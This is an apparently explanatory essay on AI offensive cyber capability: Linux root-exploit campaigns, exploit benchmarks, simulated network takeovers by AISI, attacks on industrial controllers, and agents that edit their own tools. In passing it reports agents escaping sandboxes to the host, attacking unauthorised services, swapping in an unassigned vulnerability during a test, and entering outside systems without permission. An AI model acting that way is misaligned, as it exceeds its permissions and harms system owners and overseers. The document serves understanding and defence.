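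The first proof covered 8,500 lines of C, ran to 200,000 lines and took 11 person-years. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100 person-years. Dividing the system into separate parts can reduce the effort, and AI may now reduce it much further, as Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries suggest.

### Sound designs and faulty implementations

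A barrier can have a sound design but a faulty implementation. The rule that a chip should run only firmware with a valid signature is sound, but in Caliptra the software that applied it contained a mistake. A patch can correct that kind of mistake without changing the rule. An access matrix that let every employee at the accounting firm write to the payroll program would instead be a design fault, and even a perfect kernel would enforce it.

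An AI's skill with software matters most when a protection is implemented incorrectly, because the AI may find the flaw and write an exploit for it. The same skill can help defenders find the flaw first. Skill with software gives almost no advantage against a correctly implemented check of a random 128-bit secret, and none against the wiring of a read-only memory chip.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an implementation is sound. In 2021 the US military research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. That is encouraging, but Anderson had explained in 1972 why such tests prove little. The Air Force used "tiger teams" of experts who tried to break into its computers, and no known team had failed at the time. If a team did fail, he wrote, the security of the system would still be unknown,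 because the result depended so much on who was in the team.

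## How often can an AI turn limited access into full control of a machine?

When an agent with an employee's account tries to replace the accounting firm's payroll program, the kernel blocks it. But the Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and a single mistake in some parts of it can let an ordinary user become root. In October 2026, OpenAI set agents to look for such mistakes. The agents wrote working exploits for 948 of them, at an average cost of about $1,280.

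### Why debugging skill carries over

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company did not explicitly train the model to exploit vulnerabilities. It says this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

The function `make_pile`, the earlier example of decompilation, shows how similar debugging is to looking for vulnerabilities. It reserves memory for a list of $n$ numbers and then writes the first one. If $n$ is 0, it reserves no memory for the list but still writes a number, possibly over something that another part of the program needs. A programmer debugging a crash and an attacker looking for a vulnerability would both have to work out what values $n$ can take, notice that nothing rules out 0, and run the function with 0 to confirm the mistake. The programmer would then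 add a check for 0, while the attacker would try to find out whether the overwritten memory is useful.

An agent also gets clear feedback on an exploit, because its program either ends up with root's permissions or doesn't. The byte check that let weaker models rebuild *Modern Warfare 2* gave similarly clear feedback. On a virtual machine, the agent can fail hundreds of times with little harm, since a crash only requires a restart.

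### From one flaw to working exploits

In May 2025, an AI's discovery of a single new flaw in the Linux kernel made the news. The security researcher Sean Heelan had given OpenAI's o3 model about 12,000 lines of the kernel's code for sharing files over a network, and o3 found a memory bug that nobody had reported. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that Heelan also tested models on a flaw he already knew about. The o3 model found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

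Turning a flaw into a working exploit is usually harder than finding it. Anthropic tested exploit writing on vulnerabilities that its Opus 4.6 model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced only 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched these vulnerabilities, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, so none of the exploits would have given an attacker control of a whole computer.

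Anthropic also tried Mythos Preview on programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. In ten cases, the model took full control of what a fully patched program did next, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Such cases were rare among the roughly 7,000 starting points Anthropic tried, although years of fuzzing had already removed many of the easier bugs.

Some of Mythos Preview's other exploits did reach full control. It wrote exploits that gave ordinary users root access on Linux and other operating systems. An exploit it wrote for FreeBSD, a Unix-like system used mostly on servers, gave root access to someone with no account. It also combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

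### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Anthropic's examples don't show how many such flaws an ordinary computer has. OpenAI's October run gives a much better idea, because its agents searched all the kernel code that seemed worth attacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes how they searched it.

The first agents picked out security-relevant code that users with few permissions can reach. This was about 7% of the kernel, or 2.8 million lines, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*. A second group read that code and listed possible flaws within 12 hours. Over the next 30 hours, other agents tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine. The last group wrote exploits and tested them on machines running a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections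 on.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents could trigger | 1,724 |
| Of these, flaws that seemed able to give root | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents successfully exploited about 94% of the flaws that seemed able to give root, though they may have ruled out the hardest flaws at the previous stage. Counting exploits that traced back to the same mistake only once reduces the total from 1,169 to 948.

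Agents failed to trigger 584 of the possible flaws. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model apparently explained only about 3% of them. Some of the others may be real flaws that the agents couldn't reach in the test set-up.

On average, the agents found one way to become root in every 3,000 lines they searched. That rate is consistent with the rule of thumb Heiser cites, of one to three bugs per thousand lines, though it seems high for software that runs much of the internet. By that rule, the code contained between 2,800 and 8,400 bugs of all kinds.

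For the run, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model that it trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), so most of the increase seems to come from the better model rather than from how OpenAI organised the agents. Outside experts OpenAI consulted had never seen some of the exploitation techniques, so the agents were not simply repeating published methods.

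### Flaws that other people had already found

Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By the time OpenAI finished its scan and analysis on the tenth day, kernel maintainers had patched 61 flaws, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299. Others had probably found the 61 and the 299 first, because together they make 360, the number of flaws that OpenAI did not count as unknown.

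If so, more than a third of the flaws OpenAI reported have some independent confirmation. It also means an attacker can't count on a flaw staying secret, since several groups are searching the same code. By November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had heard that fixes were coming in faster than new reports.

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits had reached root through a different zero-day from the one OpenAI had assigned. Those 20 would still have given an attacker full control, but the mistake mattered to OpenAI because patching the assigned flaw would have left the other one open. OpenAI tightened the rules and added a separate check that each exploit used the right flaw.

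OpenAI's security researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. That review is a large part of the work, but the $1,213,430 bill for the run covers only the use of the model. LWN, a Linux news site, described the same bottleneck at Anthropic in the spring, when Nicholas Carlini's team had more than 500 kernel crashes waiting for a person to confirm they were real problems. Some of the models' findings were still made up. An attacker can skip most of that review, because an exploit that works needs no confirmation and a false alarm harms nobody.

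OpenAI also valued the 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for one such exploit. This is a poor estimate of what they would sell for, since no contest would buy 948 at the usual price. But the comparison shows how far the cost of producing an exploit has fallen below what people recently paid for one.

### What happened on a hardened kernel

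Google's kernelCTF programme pays people who can become root on a kernel with extra protections. Google also removes features an attacker might use, so an ordinary user can reach less of the code. OpenAI tested its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF. In 112 hours they wrote 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,568 each, as well as 25 programs that leaked information from the kernel. In the whole of 2026, kernelCTF had accepted 26 root exploits that used zero-days.

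Each exploit cost about 23% more than on the ordinary desktop system. The extra protection doesn't seem to have made much difference to someone who needs just one exploit and has a few thousand dollars.

The hardening may still have removed most of the ways in. OpenAI spent about 37 times as much on the desktop run, so nobody can tell from the totals of 948 and 21 how many flaws each system contained. Suppose an ordinary user can reach only 30 exploitable flaws on the hardened kernel. The first 21 might be cheap to find, but spending another million dollars would produce at most nine more, and the average cost of finding all 30 would be about $34,000 per flaw. The average cost in a short run is therefore weak evidence of how soon the flaws will run out.

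The number of flaws matters more to defenders than to attackers. Developers might patch 30 flaws in a few weeks, and the system would then have none of that kind until somebody introduced another. The desktop system has 948 known flaws and probably more undiscovered, so removing them all would take much longer.

OpenAI estimated that kernelCTF would pay about $1.5 million for the 21 exploits if it accepted them all. One recent prize suggests that the estimate is plausible. A team at Seoul National University received $92,337 for a single exploit of a flaw called Bad Epoll (gHale, 2026, *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*).

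### Is an ordinary account as good as root?

OpenAI's researchers concluded that, in the near and medium term, access to an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches should count as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". For the accounting firm, this would mean treating anyone who stole an employee's password as if they had stolen the administrator's.

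For a Linux server that is behind on its patches, the evidence supports this well. A patch shows everyone where the flaw was, so the attacker no longer has to find it. Suppose the firm's server has missed the patches for the 61 flaws that maintainers fixed during OpenAI's run, and the attacker's model has only a 5% chance of writing a working exploit for each. The chance that at least one works is

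$$1-0.95^{61} \approx 0.96$$

The chances aren't independent, since a model that fails on one flaw will often fail on similar ones. Some of the flaws will be in parts of the kernel that the server doesn't use. But even if only 20 are relevant, the same calculation gives about 64%. A 5% success rate is also very low by the standards of late 2026.

OpenAI's conclusion is arguably too mild, because its agents worked on the latest kernel. A fully patched machine would still have had the 588 flaws that nobody else had reported. It was protected mainly because few people had a model good enough to find those flaws. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security testing.

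Cheaper models can already find vulnerabilities, which is one step in taking control of a machine. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a system that searches a medium-sized program for them for about $150 with Anthropic's Opus or $30 with its Sonnet. The system doesn't write exploits. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, reached the same conclusion at a cost similar to Sonnet's, although it used far more tokens. A model small enough to run on an ordinary workstation was not yet good enough.

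The conclusion is weaker for systems other than Linux. Mythos Preview's root exploits on other operating systems suggest that Linux isn't unusual, but nobody has published a comparable count for Windows or macOS. The conclusion would be wrong for seL4 in a configuration with proofs, because the proven code has no such flaws. It also assumes that the attacker can run their own programs, which a visitor to the firm's website normally can't do.

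A sandbox can block many of the requests that a kernel exploit depends on, so OpenAI recommends adding sandboxes and virtual machines. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the computers hosting them.

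Root access is also not quite full control, because an AI with root would still need another vulnerability to get past a firmware signature check or to copy a key from a separate signing device.

### How often an AI can exploit a particular flaw

In the Linux run, the agents could choose from thousands of possible flaws and ignore any that looked unpromising. The ExploitGym benchmark instead gives an agent an input that triggers a known vulnerability, and the agent has to turn it into a working exploit. The 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel, and in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

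When *ExploitGym* (2026) appeared in May, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). The models still succeeded on some tasks with widely used defences switched on. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reported scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The test seems to have changed in the six months between the 17% and 48.5% scores, so only scores from the same announcement are safe to compare. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a score of 39.5% in June. That is higher than the November score of its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, even though OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the successor did better on a version called ExploitGym2. The November test also used targets on another machine.

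The November scores support what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored only about six points below GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work. GPT-6 Cyber scored more than 16 points above GPT-5.6 Cyber, which also had security training, so most of the improvement seems to have come from a better underlying model. Astra's training may have included some security work, though, so its score doesn't show what coding skill alone would achieve.

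GPT-6 Cyber still failed on about half the benchmark's tasks. This fits with the 94% success rate on Linux, because an attacker who can choose among hundreds of flaws doesn't have to exploit any particular one. The benchmark is a better guide when only one or two flaws are available, as on a small system that its owner patches promptly.

Models may pass some of these tests by recalling vulnerabilities from their training data. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra couldn't exploit the assigned vulnerability, so it recalled a different one and used that. To reduce this problem, OpenAI built another test from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the test.

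The agents in the Linux run also had the source code. In a test on web applications without source code access, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack*, and Astra found 32%. Web applications differ too much from kernels for these figures to show how much the missing source code affected the results. An agent that has a program's binary can decompile it, but an agent attacking a website from outside can't read its source code or binary.

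### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that Astra can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction, given suitable tools and access.

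GPT-5.6 was rated High, one level below Critical. It could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that it couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself in testing. The main difference between the levels is therefore whether the model can complete an attack alone. Even a Critical rating covers "many" well-protected systems, not all, and assumes the model has the necessary access.

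The rating also measures the model's ability, not whether it will comply with a request. In a test called RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, which involved widely used business software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. It failed only one task, so the test must have had only about 20. A version of Astra with more safeguards refused every task.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a service it had no permission to touch. Without special safety instructions, it did so in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions, it never did. At the 0.07% rate, a company that started 10,000 similar runs could expect about seven such attacks.

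### What people outside OpenAI have confirmed

Nobody outside OpenAI had published a repeat of the whole Linux run by late November 2026. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced a day after the Linux results. TechRadar said the report read like "guerilla marketing" for the model. OpenAI also chose the target and the comparison model.

But the flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers 304 of its most serious findings with proposed patches, and the maintainers can check whether the code is wrong. Mozilla, which already uses the model, checked 81 Firefox vulnerabilities and classified all of them as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, said GPT-6 Cyber had found them even though Mozilla had already used several generations of advanced models to harden the browser.

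OpenSec, a smaller company, has also reported a complete attack. Its AI system, Antara, found a 12-year-old flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network and worked out how to use it to become root, according to The Geek's *В Linux нашли опасную уязвимость, которая оставалась незамеченной 12 лет*. The attacker needs no account, only a connection to a server that has this kind of file sharing switched on. The account of how much Antara did alone is OpenSec's own, but the flaw is certainly real. TechRadar's *Linux users beware* credits its discovery to Jérémy Jean, of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, who submitted a fix in August, before OpenSec sent its exploit to the maintainers.

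Mythos missed Bad Epoll, the flaw that won the Seoul team its prize, although it had found a related flaw in the same section of the kernel. Bad Epoll depends on very precise timing, and the researcher Jaeyoung Chung later found it by hand. According to SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026), the exploit is reliable and can reach root even from inside the Chrome browser's sandbox. Mythos's search therefore didn't prove that this code was safe, and OpenAI's count of 948 likewise includes only the flaws its agents managed to find and exploit.

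## Do results on single machines carry over to company networks and industrial equipment?

An agent that gains root access to one computer controls that computer, but this access rarely extends to the other computers on a company's network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security in every run they completed. However, nobody was defending that network. There is much less evidence about industrial equipment.

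### What a network adds to a single machine

Suppose the accounting firm has grown to 300 employees. Its website, payroll and staff files are now on separate servers, everyone has a laptop, and two people look after security. An agent that takes over the website's server has to find out what else is on the network. The agents in OpenAI's Linux run could read the kernel's source code, but there may be no complete description of this network, so the agent has to send messages to other machines and see which ones reply.

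The payroll server also has its own list of who may do what. Having root on the website's server gives the agent no permissions on the payroll server, so it needs a password or key that the payroll server accepts, or a vulnerability it can reach over the network. A password from the website's server may work, because administrators sometimes use the same one on several machines. But the agent's Linux exploit won't work on the employees' Windows laptops, the printers or the router, which all run different software.

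The two security staff may also be watching. Many companies install software on each computer that reports unusual behaviour, and their staff can disconnect a machine or cancel a password within minutes. In the Linux run, an agent that crashed its virtual machine only had to restart it. If an agent crashes the payroll server, somebody will probably investigate. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file that the agent needed.

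### How success falls over a chain of steps

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps in a fixed order, the agent has a 95% chance of success at each, and a single failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

An agent that almost never fails at any one step would still fail at about four attacks in five. To succeed half the time, it would need a 97.9% chance of succeeding at each step.

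The odds are better in real attempts, because an agent that notices a failure can often try again. If it can retry each step once, with the same 95% chance, it gets past a given step 99.75% of the time and completes the whole chain about 92% of the time. A second route also improves the odds. If two routes share no steps and the agent has a 19% chance on each, it has about a 35% chance of completing at least one.

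Retries are riskier when security staff are monitoring the system. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of raising an alert that leads them to disconnect the agent. The agent then has about a 19% chance of getting through 32 actions unnoticed, but only about a 4% chance if retries bring the total to 64. The chance of staying unnoticed falls as an attack gets longer, as does the chance of completing it.

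### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) modeled on a company's. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The models could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt, and their performance was still improving as they approached that limit.

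| Model | Complete takeovers | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps) | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) | April 2026 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Later in 2026 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the last from OpenAI. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 2 rather than 3, but a difference that small means little with ten attempts per model. A model that succeeds 7 times in 10 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better than the newer Mythos Preview.

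The Opus 4.6 result is a rough check on the assumption that the steps are independent and equally hard. If they were, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole attack in about 22% of attempts. Opus 4.6 completed none in about ten attempts, which would happen only about 9% of the time at that rate. More likely, a few of the steps are much harder than the rest. Retrying helps little if a model can't do one of those steps at all.

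AISI also tests the same models on self-contained hacking tasks, which allows a comparison between single systems and a network. In May, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had 40 times as many tokens and still failed in 4 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt but took over the network only three times. In the spring of 2026, then, skill on single systems carried over only partly to networks, although some of the gap is probably because the network attack was longer.

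AISI acknowledges that the attacker already has network access when the test begins, that the range has no defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm at a real company. In April, AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### A harder network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing valuable research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

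Zero Energy has separate sets of accounts and Windows computers for the company's offices, its research and the management of the network. Administrators work from a special computer, and software on the machines looks for suspicious programs. AISI had planted weaknesses in The Last Ones that led to a full takeover. Zero Energy had no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI gave the models no login and told them only the goal, to gain administrator control of the Windows computers used for research.

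GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that a fault in the test equipment cut its other run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, despite its 7 out of 10 on the easier range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful attack at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models ran experiments and built their own tools during the attack, a kind of research AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

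Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run was on the same one. More successes there would not show how the model would do on a network whose administrators had made different mistakes.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI set up a router incorrectly, so the models could reach internal systems from the start and didn't have to break in through the outward-facing machines. It also switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers had no patches from September 2026 or later.

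The biggest omission was a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so staff who noticed it within two hours would have had more than 13 hours to disconnect the affected machines. But GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours, so the time available to defenders fell by about two thirds from one model to the next.

A real network may also be weaker than Zero Energy, which was small and new and lacked the forgotten accounts and old software that companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggested that the simulation may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. However, Zero Energy had no cloud services for managing accounts, which most organisations use, so it is a poor guide to that part of their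 defences.

Haigh said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. A result from one undefended network isn't enough to estimate that share.

Tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, also suggest that a perfect score on Zero Energy overstates what Astra can do elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% on Irregular's attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any in the top category, "Elite".

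AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to attack networks. This limitation matters less if a similar model is available without safeguards, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. On the ranges, the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

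Some evidence comes from real systems. When AISI had several models assess a copy of systems it uses, every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) and *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describe how AI laboratories' agents entered outside organisations' real systems without authorisation during 2026.

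### Attacking from outside without the source code

GPT-6 Cyber found only 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in web applications whose source code it couldn't see, but it completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench. In the first test, the model had to search each application without knowing where the flaws were, and every flaw it missed lowered its score. In each RemoteExploitBench task, it has to get an attack to work against a particular target. ETV Bharat reports that the model's only failure was an exploit that it couldn't get to work remotely.

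In 2024, GPT-4 showed an even larger gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested it on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given a published description of each flaw but only 7% without one, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities*. The difference arose mostly because the descriptions told the model what to look for.

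A recall of 40% is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. Suppose a website has ten vulnerabilities and the model has an independent 40.3% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one is

$$1-(1-0.403)^{10} \approx 0.994$$

An attacker would almost certainly find at least one of the ten flaws to start from, but if the website had only two, the chance would fall to about 64%. A defender who used the same model to find and fix the flaws would, on average, leave six of the ten in place. In practice, flaws that are easy for an attacker to find are also easy for a defender to find, so the defender will probably have fixed many of the ones that an attacker's model would find.

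### Stolen passwords

Many attackers don't need a vulnerability. If an employee types a password into a fake login page, the attacker can sign in to the real one with all the employee's permissions. No patch prevents this, and the company's computers process the login like any other. Many security specialists therefore think stolen passwords matter more to most users than new exploits.

They are probably right about getting into a network. Each of OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits works only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine, and a stolen password is a common way to reach that point. But an attacker who has logged in to an employee's account may then use an exploit to gain root access.

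After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to replace passwords with passkeys where they can. A passkey is a private key stored on the user's phone or computer, which signs a fresh message at each login. The device uses it only with the genuine site, so an employee can't be tricked into giving it to a fake one. Where passkeys aren't available, the NCSC recommends a second check at login, such as a code from the employee's phone.

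### Power plants and factories

Factories, waterworks and power stations use controllers, which are small computers that read sensors and operate machinery such as pumps and valves. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on such a site, with nobody defending it, as in The Last Ones. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack machinery. In May the newer version became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

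Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, connected an OpenAI model to a mock power plant and told it almost nothing about the plant. The model worked out which devices were industrial equipment and which were ordinary computers. It then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective relays, according to Help Net Security.

A protective relay measures the electricity in a line and signals a circuit breaker to cut the power when it detects a fault. The two flaws exposed the relays' settings and the rules for when the breakers open. Dragos did not describe the model changing a setting or opening a breaker, so the result is evidence that the model could read important information, but not that it could control the equipment. The information would still help an attacker, who needs to understand a plant to manipulate it deliberately. Dragos sells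 protection against such attacks, and it reported the result as part of OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Cyber.

Permission can be the easiest requirement to meet in an old plant. Many controllers accept commands from any computer that can reach them, because their designers assumed only the plant's own staff would have access. Plants keep these controllers for decades, and installing a patch may mean stopping production. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed, and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

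Attackers who get this far often don't know what to do next. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes one who locked operators out of a food plant's central controller by changing its password and, in a separate case, an attacker who erased a controller's settings. Kaspersky, a security company, calls many such attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". These two attacks did harm without requiring much knowledge of the machinery, but making a plant do something specific is far harder than stopping it.

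A controller's program might contain a rule to switch on output 7 when input 12 goes above 400. An agent can copy that rule perfectly even if nothing in the program shows that output 7 opens a steam valve and input 12 is a pressure gauge. That information may exist only in the plant's drawings or in an engineer's memory. A language model's training data includes a good deal about power stations in general, which helped Dragos's model recognise the equipment, but the model can't work out from that data how the builders wired one particular plant.

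Timing matters too. Suppose a controller closes a valve once a tank contains 10,000 litres, and water flows in at 50 litres a second. The old program checks the level ten times a second, so the tank receives at most about 5 litres too much. A new program makes the same decision for every reading but checks only once every 20 seconds, so the tank can receive up to 1,000 litres too much. A test that compared only the programs' decisions for each reading would not reveal this difference.

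Engineers can't fully check a new controller program by running it alongside the old one, as the accounting firm does with payroll. They can let the new program read the sensors and record what it would have done while the old program controls the equipment. But a controller's actions change its next readings. If the new program had opened a valve a little further, the pressure would have fallen and the program would have had to respond to that, but the recording contains only the pressures that the old program produced. To find out how the new program handles its own effects, the engineers need an accurate simulation of the plant, or they have to let it run the real one. A payroll mistake can be corrected the following month, but a mistake in a real plant could burst a boiler, and restoring the old program wouldn't repair it.

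## Could an AI rewrite itself?

An AI agent is also software running on somebody's computers, so rewriting it has the same four requirements as rewriting a payroll program. But an agent has several parts, often on different machines. The model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Training code produced the weights. One program loads them and does the arithmetic, and another gives the model its tools and instructions.

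| Part | Permission needed | Computing power needed | How to tell whether a change helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that runs the model | To change software on the servers that hold the model | Little | Compare its speed and output with the old version's |
| Tools and instructions | To change the agent's folder, often on the user's own computer | Little to edit, more to test | Give the old and new agents the same tasks |
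| Training code | To change the developer's code | Little to edit, but perhaps a full training run to see the effect | Speed is easy to measure, but judging the resulting model means training it first |
| Weights | To replace the file and restart the program that loads it | Almost none to overwrite, a great deal to train | Test many abilities, because a change can improve one and damage another |

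Suppose an employee of the accounting firm runs a coding agent on a laptop, using a model in an AI company's data centre. The agent may be able to edit its own tools, which are on the laptop. But the laptop only exchanges messages with the data centre, so even root access to the laptop gives the agent no way to change the model's weights. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own server, an agent with root access to that server could overwrite every weight in minutes, but it would be difficult to know what values to replace them with.

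### Why weights are not source code

To raise the overtime rate in a payroll program, a programmer finds the line that contains the rate and changes it. A model's weights have no such line for "good at Rust". A toy model with only two weights shows part of the reason. It represents each question as two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates

$$\text{answer} = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, the model's answer to the question (1, 2) is 8, and its answer to (2, 1) is 7. Suppose the first answer should be 10 and the second is already right. Raising $w_2$ to 4 corrects the first answer but changes the second to 8. Both answers are right only when $w_1 = 4/3$ and $w_2 = 13/3$, and neither number means anything by itself.

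Training finds such values in small steps. It adds up the squares of the errors to get a total, $E$, works out how $E$ would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces $E$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - 0.05\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}$$

The first step changes the weights to 2.2 and 3.4. The first answer improves from 8 to 9, but the second gets worse, from 7 to 7.8. After 44 steps, both answers are within 0.01 of their correct values.

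School algebra is enough to solve the toy model directly. But the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and each weight can affect very many answers. Nobody knows how to write "finds bugs well" as a set of equations. Researchers can sometimes change a single fact by editing the weights behind it. To add a broad ability, developers train the model on many examples and then test it.

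An AI with permission to edit its own weights would face the same problem. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares its position to that of human programmers, who have access to their own source code in the form of DNA but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

### An agent that edited its own tools

An agent's tools and instructions are ordinary code and text, so it can rewrite them much as it would any other program. The best-documented example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead.

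The experiment started with an agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and replacing their entire contents. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. A separate model read the record of a task that this version had failed and suggested one general improvement. The agent made the change to its own code, and the system gave the new version a programming test. The system kept every version that could still edit code, even if its score had fallen, because a later change might build on it. Only about half of the new versions met this requirement.

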